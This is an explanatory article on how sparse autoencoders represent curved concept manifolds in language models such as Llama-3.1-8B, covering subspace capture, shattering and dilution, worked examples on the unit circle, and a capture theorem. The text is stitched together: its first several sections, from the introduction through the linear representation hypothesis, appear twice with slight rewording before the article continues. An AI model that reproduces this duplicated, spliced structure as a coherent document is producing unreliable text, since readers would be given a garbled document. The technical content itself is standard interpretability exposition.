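# How sparse autoencoders represent a manifold: subspace capture and shattering

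## Sparse autoencoders and concepts that lie on curves

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train to break the internal signals of a larger one into parts that a person can interpret. It is a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. Each part is a straight direction, but some concepts inside language models, such as the days of the week, seem to lie along curves and surfaces. Straight directions can represent a curve in two ways. In *subspace capture*, a few directions span the whole flat space that contains the curve. In *shattering*, many directions each represent one short stretch of the curve.

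### From an activation vector to latents

A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words), passing each one through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model's state at a token is a list of numbers called the *activation vector*. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, this vector has 4,096 entries, so it is a point in 4,096-dimensional space.

A sparse autoencoder takes in such a vector $x$ and tries to rebuild it from a few ingredients. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard version as

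$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

The left-hand formula is the encoder. It subtracts a learned offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ from $x$, then computes a score for each of its $n$ units, or *latents*, as a weighted sum of the resulting entries plus a constant. ReLU replaces every negative score with zero. The result, $z$, is a list of $n$ nonnegative activations. The right-hand formula is the decoder. Each latent has its own *decoder direction*, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the sum of these directions, each scaled by its latent's activation, plus the offset. Because activations cannot be negative, a latent can add its direction to the reconstruction but cannot subtract it.

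Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make the reconstruction error $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2$ small over a very large number of activation vectors. There are usually many more latents than dimensions (at least 32,768 latents for Llama's 4,096 dimensions in the experiments below). If all of them could be active together, they could reconstruct almost any vector without any single latent being informative, so the designer also forces most latents to be zero on any given input.

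One way to enforce sparsity is an L1 penalty, which adds $\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$, the sum of the activations times a constant that the designer tunes, to the training loss. A latent goes to zero if activating it reduces the error by less than it adds to the penalty. The penalty also pulls the latents that should be active below the values that would reconstruct best, so activation strengths understate how strongly a feature is present, as *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out. The other common rule, TopK, replaces the penalty by keeping the $k$ largest scores and setting the rest to zero. The designer therefore chooses the *sparsity budget* $k$ directly, and the main loss contains only reconstruction error. With TopK, however, some latents stop ranking among the $k$ largest, receive no further training signal and never activate again. Gao and colleagues saw up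 to 90% of latents die this way without countermeasures, and with them reduced this to 7% in an autoencoder of 16 million latents trained on GPT-4.

### The linear representation hypothesis, and the weekday

The idea that concepts correspond to straight directions is older than sparse autoencoders. In 2013, researchers working on word embeddings noticed that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as if a single direction stood for gender. The *linear representation hypothesis* generalises from such cases. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) splits it into the claims that every concept lies along a one-dimensional line and that a model's state is a sparse sum of such lines. If both hold, a sparse autoencoder's decoder has the right form. An activation for a sentence about Paris in the rain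 would be some amount of a Paris direction plus some amount of a rain direction, and a good sparse autoencoder would have one latent for each.

The days of the week form a cycle, with Monday next to both Tuesday and Sunday, and a circle can represent this order in two dimensions. If each day instead had its own direction, either present or absent, and the seven directions were nearly perpendicular, every pair of days would be about equally far apart, so the distances would not reflect the order. Engels and colleagues found circles for weekdays and months in the language models GPT-2-small and Mistral 7B by clustering the decoder directions of sparse autoencoders.

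Engels and colleagues also define when a two-dimensional feature is more than two one-dimensional features side by side. It must be impossible to rotate or shift the axes so that the feature splits into two statistically independent quantities, or into two that never occur together. Latitude and longitude could well fail this test because they may vary independently. Dog breeds, with an axis for each breed, fail because the breeds never occur together. A circle passes because its coordinates satisfy $x^2+y^2=1$, so each constrains the other, and both are non-zero almost everywhere. Real activations never meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues score how reducible each cluster is. Their weekday cluster scored as less reducible than typical clusters.

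In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) list the circles among the counterexamples to the hypothesis's strong form, that all features are directions. The weak form, that some features are directions, is still tenable, but they doubt it should be called a hypothesis, since hardly any result could refute it. They also observe that a substantial share of the literature assumes the hypothesis to justify its tools, including sparse autoencoders.

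In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah argues that the usual wording conflates the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly, meaning that different features add and that a feature's intensity scales its vector. He thinks linearity is the more fundamental property, and a circular feature can have it. He also concedes that one could probably describe any multidimensional feature as a collection of one-dimensional ones. Evidence of continuity would favour the circle, for instance if a model placed "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday. The weekday result casts doubt on the assumption of one direction per concept, but I see no reason in it to give up the claim that features add.

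## Sparse autoencoders and concepts that lie on curves

In mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks compute, a sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to break the internal signals of a larger one into parts that a person can interpret. Each part is a direction in the space of those signals, but some concepts inside language models, such as the days of the week, seem to lie along curves and surfaces. Directions can represent a curve in two ways. In *subspace capture*, a few directions together span the whole flat space that contains the curve. In *shattering*, many directions each represent one short stretch of it.

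### From an activation vector to latents

A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words), passing each through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model's state at a token is a list of numbers called the *activation vector*. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the list has 4,096 entries, so one can picture the state as a point in 4,096-dimensional space.

A sparse autoencoder takes in such a vector $x$ and rebuilds it from a few ingredients. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard version as

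$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

The left-hand formula is the encoder. It subtracts a learned offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ from $x$, then computes a score for each of its $n$ units, or *latents*, as a weighted sum of the resulting entries plus a constant. ReLU replaces negative scores with zero, giving $z$, a list of $n$ activations. The right-hand formula is the decoder. Each latent has its own *decoder direction*, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the sum of these directions, each scaled by its latent's activation, plus the offset. Because activations are never negative, a latent can add its direction to the reconstruction but cannot subtract it.

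Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make the reconstruction error $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2$ small over a very large number of activation vectors. There are usually many more latents than dimensions (32,768 latents is common for Llama's 4,096 dimensions), so if all the latents could be active together, they could reconstruct almost any activation vector without any single latent being informative. The designer therefore also forces most latents to be zero on any given input.

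One way to encourage sparsity is an L1 penalty, which adds $\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$ to the training loss, where $\lVert z\rVert_1$ is the sum of the activations and $\lambda$ is a constant that the designer tunes. A latent goes to zero if it reduces the error by less than it adds to the penalty. But the penalty also shrinks the latents that should be active below the values that would reconstruct best. Activation strengths therefore understate how strongly a feature is present, as *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out.

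The other common rule, TopK, drops the penalty. The encoder keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero, so the designer chooses the *sparsity budget* $k$ directly. However, some latents stop ranking among the $k$ largest, receive no further training signal and never activate again. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents became dead in this way without countermeasures. With countermeasures, only 7% were dead in an autoencoder of 16 million latents trained on GPT-4.

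### The linear representation hypothesis, and the weekday

The idea that models represent concepts as straight directions is older than sparse autoencoders. In 2013, researchers working on word embeddings noticed that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as if a single direction stood for gender. The *linear representation hypothesis* generalises from such cases. Engels, Michaud and colleagues split it into two claims in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024). The first is that every concept lies along a line, and the second is that a model's activation is a sparse sum of vectors along such lines. If both hold, a sparse autoencoder's decoder has the right form. The activation for a sentence about Paris in the rain would be some amount of a Paris direction plus some amount of a rain direction, and a good sparse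 autoencoder would have one latent for each.

The days of the week form a cycle, with Monday next to both Sunday and Tuesday. Giving each day its own direction, either present or absent and nearly perpendicular to the other six, would represent this cycle poorly because every pair of days would be about equally far apart. A circle can represent it in two dimensions. Engels and colleagues found such circles for weekdays and months in two language models, GPT-2-small and Mistral 7B, by clustering the decoder directions of sparse autoencoders.

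Engels and colleagues also define when a two-dimensional feature is more than two one-dimensional features side by side. No rotation or shift of the axes may turn it into two statistically independent quantities, or into two that never occur together. Latitude and longitude could well fail this test because they may vary independently. Dog breeds, with an axis for each breed, fail because an input that activates one breed leaves the others at zero. A circle passes because its coordinates satisfy $x^2+y^2=1$, so each constrains the other, and both are non-zero almost everywhere. Real activations never meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how reducible a feature is. Their weekday cluster scored as less reducible than typical clusters.

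Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list the circles among the counterexamples to the strong form of the hypothesis, which holds that *all* features are directions. The circles don't refute the weak form, which holds that *some* features are directions, but they doubt that this form should be called a hypothesis because it is so hard to falsify. They also observe that a substantial share of the literature assumes the hypothesis to justify its tools, including sparse autoencoders.

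Chris Olah argues in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the usual wording of the linear representation hypothesis combines two separate claims. One is that features are one-dimensional. The other is that they behave linearly, meaning that different features add and that a feature's intensity scales its vector. He thinks linear behaviour is the more fundamental property, and a circular feature can have it. He concedes that one could probably describe any multidimensional feature as a collection of one-dimensional ones. Continuity would favour the circular description, for instance if a model placed "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday.

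On Olah's reading, the weekday example is compatible with activations being sums of concepts' contributions, and undermines only the assumption that each concept has one direction. This is still a difficulty for sparse autoencoders. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Projecting Assumptions* that every sparse autoencoder builds in assumptions about how a model encodes concepts, and that these assumptions shape what the autoencoder can detect.

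### Curves and surfaces in Llama-3.1-8B

Usha Bhalla, Thomas Fel and colleagues looked for more such shapes, which they call *manifolds*, in Llama-3.1-8B. In mathematics, a manifold is a space that looks flat up close, as a circle looks like a line and a sphere looks like a plane. Here the word means a curved, low-dimensional set on which the activations for one concept appear to lie. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a post from the interpretability company Goodfire, presents their work to general readers.

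They picked the concepts in advance. For temperature, they ran 150 sentences of the form "Today it's … degrees Fahrenheit outside" through the model and recorded the layer 19 activation vector for the last token, by which point the model has processed the whole sentence. Only the number changes between sentences, so the differences between the vectors should come mostly from the temperature. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Plotting the vectors along the first few of these directions shows the shape they form.

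| Concept | Shape | Inputs | What varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day of the week | circle | 420 | a clock time and a weekday |
| Year | helix | 199 | the year |
| Temperature | line | 150 | degrees Fahrenheit |
| Age | line | 99 | a person's age in years |
| Colour | paraboloid (a bowl) | about 900 | the hex code that web pages use for a colour |
| Geography | branching tree | about 4,000 | coordinates and the country they fall in |
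| Formality | line | 1,000 | sentences from a study of online writing |
| Sentence length | line | 5,000 | text from WikiText |
| Political bias | one-dimensional, continuous | varies | an existing dataset that GPT-5 expanded |

The shapes for days, years and colours are a problem for the linear hypothesis, but the straight lines in this list are not. The weekday prompts include a clock time, which could bring out positions between one day and the next. The model also appears to use the shapes, since moving an activation along several of them changes the model's output.

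Bhalla, Fel and colleagues treat "manifold" as a working assumption, and there are good reasons to. A set of 99 ages gives only 99 points, and any number of curves can pass through them. A tree is not strictly a manifold, because a branching point does not look flat however far one zooms in. A plot of two or three components can also make the data look simpler than they are. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) added a third component to the weekday and month circles from Mistral 7B, and the circles turned out to be loops that weave up and down along it.

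The evidence is stronger for the order of concepts along the curve than for the curve's exact shape. For the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2-small, Modell and colleagues ranked each year by its distance along the curve from 1900 and compared the ranking with the calendar. The Spearman rank correlation was above 0.99, where 1 is perfect agreement. They also found colours arranged in the order of the colour wheel in an OpenAI text-embedding model, so the evidence for curved arrangements extends beyond Llama.

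### Two kinds of dimension

A manifold has two dimensions that are easy to confuse. The *intrinsic dimension* $q$ is how many numbers it takes to locate a point on it. The *subspace dimension* $m$ is the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the manifold.

| Manifold | Coordinates in its flat space | $q$ | $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | $(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta)$ | 1 | 2 |
| Helix | $(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta,\ \alpha\theta)$ | 1 | 3 |
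| Clifford torus | $(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta,\ \cos\phi,\ \sin\phi)$ | 2 | 4 |

A single number, the distance along the curve, locates a point on the helix, but no plane contains the whole curve. The Clifford torus is the product of two independent circles, so two angles locate a point on it, but the shape spans four dimensions. The surface of an ordinary doughnut has the same topology and fits in three, so $m$, the number of dimensions a shape spans, depends on how the shape is placed in space as well as on its topology. Similarly, the weekday loop in Mistral 7B weaves through a third component, so its $m$ is at least 3, while an ideal circle would have an $m$ of 2.

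Modell and colleagues suggest that a network uses more dimensions for a concept than it seems to need because this makes later computation easier. Much of the next layer's computation consists of weighted sums. If a quantity $t$ lies along a gentle arc, a weighted sum can recover $t$ but not $t^2$. If the curve also bends into a further dimension in proportion to $t^2$, a weighted sum can recover $t^2$ too. In their construction, making every polynomial up to order $p$ recoverable requires a curve that winds through $p+2$ dimensions, while $q$ remains 1. They offer this as a working hypothesis, and their plots are consistent with it but don't test it directly.

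A sparse autoencoder needs at least $m$ directions to span the manifold's flat space, regardless of the curve's length. If it covers the manifold patch by patch instead, the number of patches depends on $q$ and on their width. Halving the width doubles the number of patches on a circle and roughly quadruples it on a torus.

### Several manifolds at once

A sentence can mention a weekday and a temperature together, and the model has one activation vector for both. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues therefore model an activation as a sum of points, one from each manifold that is present. Leaving aside a fixed offset for each manifold,

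$$x = \sum_{i\in S} V_i\,\gamma_i(\theta_i) + \varepsilon .$$

Here $S$ is the small set of manifolds present in this input. The $q_i$ numbers in $\theta_i$ give the point's position on manifold $i$. The function $\gamma_i$ turns them into coordinates in that manifold's $m_i$-dimensional flat space, and the matrix $V_i$ places this flat space inside the model's activation space. $\varepsilon$ is a small remainder.

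The linear representation hypothesis is the special case in which every manifold is a ray, a half-line that starts at the origin. Then $q_i=m_i=1$, the only coordinate is a strength $a_i\ge 0$, the matrix $V_i$ shrinks to a single direction $v_i$, and the formula becomes

$$x = \sum_{i\in S} a_i v_i + \varepsilon ,$$

which is the decoder's sum again, with $a_i$ as the latent's activation and $v_i$ as its decoder direction.

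Modell and colleagues use a similar model that gives each feature a strength as well as a position, so that a weekday can be faintly or strongly present. When the strength varies, a circle fills in towards its centre and becomes a disc, so its dimension $q$ rises from 1 to 2 while $m$ stays at 2.

The prompt templates give only limited support to the additive part of the model. They vary one concept and keep the rest of the sentence fixed, which shows a single curve well but is a poor test of whether two curves add. Addition works cleanly when different manifolds lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so that changing the weekday barely affects the representation of temperature. Engels and colleagues include this condition in their version of the hypothesis.

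The manifold picture may also help explain two known faults of sparse autoencoders. In *feature splitting*, one concept is spread over several latents, each of which covers part of it. In *absorption*, a concept's main latent is inactive on some inputs because a more specific latent represents the concept there. For example, a latent for words that begin with S may be inactive on "snake" because a snake latent is active instead. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues suspect that both faults arise partly because the autoencoder covers a curved object with straight pieces.

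## Subspace capture, shattering and the mixture of the two

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues base their definitions on which latents are active where on the manifold, because a low reconstruction error does not show how a sparse autoencoder represents it. Two latents that are active everywhere on a curve can give the same error as fifty that are each active on only part of it.

### Three definitions

Take a manifold $\mathcal M$ whose flat space has dimension $m$, and measure its points from a fixed offset. Write $z_j(x)$ for the activation of latent $j$ at the point $x$, and $d_j$ for its decoder direction, scaled to length 1. The autoencoder *captures* the manifold at precision $\varepsilon$ if there is one fixed group $S^\ast$ of at most $m$ latents such that

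$$\Big\lVert\, x-\sum_{j\in S^\ast} z_j(x)\,d_j \Big\rVert \le \varepsilon \qquad \text{for every } x\in\mathcal M .$$

The same group of latents has to reconstruct every point on the manifold. The formula also uses the activations that the autoencoder produces, so it is not enough for the decoder to contain $m$ directions that span the flat space. If those latents are inactive on half of the manifold and other latents reconstruct that half, the autoencoder has not captured the manifold. Under capture, the latents act as coordinate axes, and it takes the $m$ activations together to locate a point on the curve.

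Shattering and dilution depend on the *active set* of a point, the set of latents with $z_j(x)>0$. In *shattering*, the active sets at different places are nearly disjoint. Each latent is active on its own patch of the manifold, so moving along the manifold switches one latent off and the next one on.

In *dilution*, the active sets overlap heavily and change gradually along the manifold, but no group of $m$ or fewer latents accounts for the whole manifold. Several latents cover each stretch redundantly, and Bhalla, Fel and colleagues say the total is often about ten times $m$. They describe dilution as tiling by groups of latents instead of single latents, while Goodfire places it between shattering and capture. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the latents are local, as in shattering, but several of them add up to the reconstruction at any one point, as in capture.

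### The unit circle

All three can be worked out by hand for a circle. The arithmetic here is an independent calculation, not a published result. Let $x=(\cos\theta,\sin\theta)$, with every angle equally likely. The circle has $m=2$, so capture needs two latents.

The directions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ span the plane, but a latent can only add a non-negative multiple of its direction, so these two reach only the quarter of the circle where both coordinates are positive. A wider angle between them does not solve the problem, because non-negative multiples of two directions still fill a wedge narrower than half the plane. For some points behind the wedge, the best available reconstruction is zero, which gives an error of 1, the full radius.

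Four latents along the positive and negative axes succeed. Their activations are

$$\max(\cos\theta,0),\quad \max(\sin\theta,0),\quad \max(-\cos\theta,0),\quad \max(-\sin\theta,0),$$

and the decoder's sum is exactly $x$. Two latents are active at almost every point, one for the horizontal coordinate and one for the vertical. A plain ReLU encoder can compute these activations exactly.

Now suppose only one latent is active at a time, and $N$ latents are spaced evenly around the circle. If the nearest latent lies at an angle $\delta$ from the point, its best activation is $\cos\delta$, which leaves an error of $\sin\delta$. The error is largest halfway between two neighboring latents, where $\delta=\pi/N$ and the error is $\sin(\pi/N)$.

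| Latents ($N$) | Worst error with one active | Variance reconstructed with one active | Cosine similarity of neighbouring directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.71 | 82% | 0 |
| 8 | 0.38 | 95% | 0.71 |
| 24 | 0.13 | 99.4% | 0.97 |

This is pure shattering. With eight latents, each covers its own 45-degree patch of the circle. The reconstruction captures 95% of the variance but misses the worst points by more than a third of the radius. The reconstructed circle consists of eight short radial segments, one along each latent's direction. The activation $\cos\delta$ falls off equally on both sides of that direction, so it indicates how far a point is from the middle of the patch but not on which side.

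The patch boundaries are arbitrary, since rotating all eight latents by the same angle gives the same error. Olah notes in Anthropic's 2024 update that a multidimensional feature contains infinitely many rays, none of which is privileged. A shattered circle has latents along $N$ of these rays. In real weekday data, the points cluster around the seven days, which could favour some latent positions over others.

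If two neighbouring latents may be active together, the error disappears. Let $\Delta=2\pi/N$ be the angle between neighbours, and let $\delta$ now be the angle from the first of them. Then

$$x=\frac{\sin(\Delta-\delta)}{\sin\Delta}\,d_1+\frac{\sin\delta}{\sin\Delta}\,d_2 ,$$

and both coefficients are non-negative whenever $x$ lies between the two directions. This shows what the decoder can express, but the encoder is more limited. For $N=8$ or $24$ the required activation has a sharp peak at the latent's own direction, and the encoder's single weighted sum can only produce a smooth one. Of these three cases, only $N=4$ gives activations that the encoder can compute exactly.

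A more redundant code avoids the difficulty. For any even $N\ge 4$, every latent within 90 degrees of the point is active, with activation $\tfrac{4}{N}\cos(\theta-\varphi_j)$, where $\varphi_j$ is the latent's own angle. The sum is again exactly $x$, and a ReLU encoder can compute it. About four latents are active at each point when there are eight in total, and about twelve when there are 24. This is dilution, since each point has far more active latents than its two coordinates require and the active set rotates with the point. Setting $N=4$ in the formula recovers the four latents along the axes.

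Trained autoencoders do learn tilings of this kind. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty on points from the unit circle. They show solutions with 4, 8 and 24 latents, in which the decoder directions spread around the circle and each latent is active on an arc. The total loss kept falling slightly as they added latents, and levelled off only after they had added dozens.

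### Reading the regime from the couplings

In a real model nobody knows the manifolds in advance, so Bhalla, Fel and colleagues also give a test that needs only a record of which latents are active on which inputs. They fit a statistical model to this record that assigns each pair of latents $a,b$ a *coupling* $J_{ab}$. The coupling is positive if the two tend to be active together and negative if they exclude one another, the other latents being held fixed. For a group $G$ of latents, the average sign is

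$$\rho(G)=\frac{1}{\binom{|G|}{2}}\sum_{a<b}\operatorname{sign}(J_{ab}),$$

where $|G|$ is the number of latents in the group and $\binom{|G|}{2}$ the number of pairs.

| Regime | Size of the group | Average sign |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | about $m$ | at least $+\tau$ |
| Shattering | much larger than $m$ | at most $-\tau$ |
| Dilution | much larger than $m$ | between $-\tau$ and $+\tau$ |

In the ideal cases, all couplings are positive for capture and negative for shattering. The definition allows any threshold $\tau$ above 0 and up to 1, and does not specify how much larger counts as "much larger".

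In capture, all the captured latents are active everywhere on the manifold, so whether they are on or off never varies there and there is no coupling to estimate. The positive couplings depend on inputs that lack the concept, where the latents all switch off together.

On the circle, with such inputs included, shattering gives $\rho=-1$ when only one latent is active at a time, because the latents in every pair exclude each other. This holds for both 8 and 24 latents. When two neighbours are active together, neighbouring pairs count as positive and all other pairs as negative. Eight latents form 28 pairs, of which 8 are neighbours, so $\rho=(8-20)/28\approx-0.43$. With 24 latents, $\rho\approx-0.83$. The eight-latent code would therefore count as shattering if $\tau$ were 0.4 and as dilution if it were 0.5. Because the label of an intermediate code depends partly on the threshold, a report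 that an autoencoder "dilutes" a manifold is more informative if it also gives the group's size and average sign.

The four latents along the axes are harder to classify. Of their six pairs, the four neighbouring ones are positive and the two opposite ones, which can never be active together, are negative, so $\rho=(4-2)/6\approx+0.33$. The group fails the strict test for capture because it has $2m$ latents and mixed signs. Yet it reconstructs every point exactly, and its latents are the two coordinate axes with each direction listed separately. Counting each opposite pair as one signed axis would leave two units that together reconstruct the whole circle, which is what capture is supposed to mean.

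### Why activations that cannot be negative blur the line

The failure of the four latents has little to do with the choice of four. Before the ReLU, a latent's score is a weighted sum plus a constant, so its score at the centre of a circle equals its average score around the circle. An input that lacks the concept adds nothing in the circle's plane, so it sits at the centre. For the latent to be inactive on such inputs, its score at the centre must be zero or less. Its average around the circle is then also zero or less, so the score cannot be positive all the way round.

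A plain ReLU latent that is off when a centred concept is absent must therefore also be off on part of the manifold, and adding latents does not change this. Every solution divides the manifold into regions, even the one with the fewest latents, but solutions differ in how large the regions are and how much they overlap. In the diluted code above, each latent is active on half the circle whether there are 4 latents or 24, so there is no specific number of latents at which a set of axes becomes a tiling.

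With a decoder offset of $(-1,-1)$, two latents with activations $1+\cos\theta$ and $1+\sin\theta$ reconstruct the circle exactly without ever going negative. But the offset applies to every input. On a sentence with no weekday in it, both latents would have to be active just to cancel the offset, whereas a sparse code should leave them inactive.

The situation changes if the circle's centre is away from the origin. Suppose that mentioning any weekday also moves the activation vector a fixed distance in a third direction, perpendicular to the circle's plane, so that inputs without a weekday no longer sit at the circle's centre. Three latents can now point outwards at 120-degree intervals, each tilted towards the third direction, with activations proportional to $1+\cos(\theta-\varphi_j)$. All three are active almost everywhere on the circle and all are off when no weekday is present, so their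 couplings are all positive. The group has three latents although $m$ is 2, because the extra latent accounts for the shift. Whether a ReLU autoencoder can achieve strict capture therefore depends on where the manifold sits relative to inputs without the concept, as well as on its shape.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues avoid this complication in their theorem about capture by assuming an idealised encoder, orthogonal matching pursuit, which in its standard form allows coefficients of either sign. In later work from the same group, *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) point out that a ReLU confines a group of latents to a cone instead of the full subspace. They instead group latents into blocks, select a block by the overall length of its coordinate vector, and let the coordinates inside it be negative.

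Experiments suggest that the solution with opposite latents matters in practice. Michaud and colleagues also trained autoencoders on artificial points whose distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2, as it would if a concept could be faintly or strongly present. The loss then stopped improving at about two latents per dimension. They think these latents probably form a basis for the subspace, with one latent for the positive half of each axis and one for the negative half. They found the same plateau with JumpReLU, a variant in which a latent is active only above a learned threshold. If they are right, trained autoencoders can capture a subspace in a way that a test requiring positive couplings would reject. I would therefore rely more on group size than on the sign of the couplings, and allow up to about $2m$ latents for capture.

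### Curve detectors, place cells and the names

The question predates sparse autoencoders for language models. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), Chris Olah and Josh Batson consider how a vision network might represent the orientation of a curve, which varies around a circle. Two neurons could encode the sine and cosine of the angle. Earlier work on curve detectors had instead found about ten neurons, each responding to its own range of orientations. Olah and Batson compare these two schemes to what neuroscience calls "variable coding", in which a neuron's activity tracks a quantity, and "value coding", in which each neuron responds to particular values of it.

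They studied the choice in a toy network, using many features arranged around a circle. Each data point had a random angle and a random strength, and activated only the features near that angle. They varied how near a feature had to be to activate, which sets how finely the network needs to resolve positions. They reported hints of "emergent discretization", in which a network represents a continuum by discrete units, but called the results extremely preliminary and suspected that the discretization at the finest scale might be a failure of optimisation.

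They asked about neurons that a network learns during its own training, whereas a sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train afterwards. A tiling by latents could therefore come from the autoencoder even if the model's own representation is continuous. Fel and colleagues report that the curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, all read from a single continuous curve manifold, so a tiling and a continuous representation can coexist within one model.

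Michaud and colleagues applied the word "tiling" to sparse autoencoders in 2025. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues introduced the distinction between capture, shattering and dilution in April 2026, and they also compare sparse autoencoders with the brain. Place cells in the hippocampus each fire when an animal is in a particular region of its surroundings, and neurons in the primary visual cortex each respond to edges near a particular orientation. Only the joint activity of many cells gives the animal's position or the edge's angle. The cells' receptive fields overlap, so the comparison fits tiling in general better than strict shattering.

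Models of biological learning suggest why non-negative units might tile. *Non-negative similarity matching* trains a network so that similar inputs produce similar outputs, with no output below zero. Two non-negative output vectors are perpendicular only if no unit is active in both. The network must therefore use separate sets of active units to give dissimilar inputs perpendicular outputs, as *A Neural Network for Semi-Supervised Learning on Manifolds* (2019) explains. For a circle, *Neuroscience-inspired online unsupervised learning algorithms* (2019) gives the solution in the limit of many units as overlapping receptive fields, each a cosine of the angle with negative values set to zero. The diluted code above has the same profile.

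In simulations on rings, *Flexible Online Representation Learning Based on Similarity Matching* (2026) again finds localised fields that tile the ring. The input similarity matrix has rank 2, as expected for points in a plane, but the output similarity matrix has high rank, so the tiling spreads a two-dimensional input over many output dimensions. These networks preserve similarities, whereas a sparse autoencoder minimises reconstruction error. The resemblance therefore supports a role for non-negativity but does not show that the same mechanism produces the tiling in both.

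*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes a closer parallel in a language model, where ten features respond to the number of characters so far in a line of text. Two of them are active at roughly 35–55 and 45–65 characters, so their ranges overlap by about half. The ranges widen as the count rises, a pattern common in biological perception of number.

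## What theory says about when each arises

A decoder may contain the few directions that span a manifold while the encoder still spreads the manifold over many other directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem about when this cannot happen.

### When low error implies capture

Call the full set of decoder directions the *dictionary*, and let the *overlap* of two directions be the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between them. The theorem concerns a manifold whose flat space has dimension $m$. It assumes that some $m$ directions in the dictionary span exactly this flat space, and that the largest overlap $\mu$ between any two directions in the dictionary satisfies

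$$\mu<\frac{1}{2m-1}.$$

If the autoencoder reconstructs every point on the manifold with error at most $\varepsilon$, then an idealised sparse encoder with the same dictionary captures the manifold with error at most a constant times $\varepsilon$.

| $m$ | Overlap must be below | Angle must exceed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/3 | 70.5° | circle |
| 3 | 1/5 | 78.5° | sphere, helix |
| 4 | 1/7 | 81.8° | Clifford torus |

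The threshold comes from how many directions it takes to cancel out. Suppose $p$ directions, each multiplied by a non-zero number, add up to zero. The other directions must cancel the one with the largest multiplier, and each contributes at most a fraction $\mu$ of that multiplier along it, so $(p-1)\mu\ge 1$. When $\mu$ is below $1/(2m-1)$, cancellation takes more than $2m$ directions. Two different combinations of at most $m$ directions then cannot produce the same point, because subtracting one from the other would leave at most $2m$ directions that add up to zero. Each point on the manifold therefore has only one representation with $m$ or fewer latents.

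The proof also covers imperfect reconstructions. Let $c^\ast$ be the exact coefficients of a point on the spanning group, and let $z$ be a sparse code whose reconstruction misses the point by at most $\varepsilon$. The difference $z-c^\ast$ then decodes to a vector of length at most $\varepsilon$. Because the latents overlap so little, a sparse combination that decodes to a short vector must have small coefficients. The activations outside the spanning group therefore add up to at most a constant times $\varepsilon$, and deleting them changes the reconstruction by no more than that. The remaining reconstruction uses only the $m$ latents, as capture requires. The constant contains the factor $1/(1-(2m-1)\mu)$, so the guarantee weakens as the overlap $\mu$ approaches the threshold. For a circle, the factor is 1.4 at an overlap of 0.1 and 10 at an overlap of 0.3.

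The argument depends on the code being sparse. A dictionary with more directions than dimensions has many combinations of directions that sum to zero, even if none of them involves only a few directions. An encoder could add one of these combinations to its code, activating many latents outside the group, without changing the reconstruction. Bhalla and colleagues exclude this case by replacing the trained encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, which picks the direction that best matches the vector, refits the coefficients of all the directions picked so far, and repeats on the remainder. A trained encoder computes every score in a single pass, without refitting.

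The assumption about the dictionary is even stronger. If the dictionary contains the spanning group and the overlaps are below the threshold, matching pursuit finds the right directions one after another and reconstructs the point exactly, so the condition on the autoencoder's own error adds little. The dictionary also cannot contain any other direction in the flat space. Any $m+1$ directions in an $m$-dimensional space have a combination that cancels, which is impossible for so few directions if their overlaps are below the threshold. In a plane, for example, no three lines can all be more than 70.5 degrees apart. The eight-latent tiling of the circle fails the condition because neighbouring directions have an overlap of 0.71. The four latents along the positive and negative axes also fail it, because opposite directions have an overlap of 1.

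The theorem implies that an ideal encoder captures a manifold if the dictionary contains a basis for the manifold's flat space and no other elements in that space. It does not show whether training produces such a dictionary.

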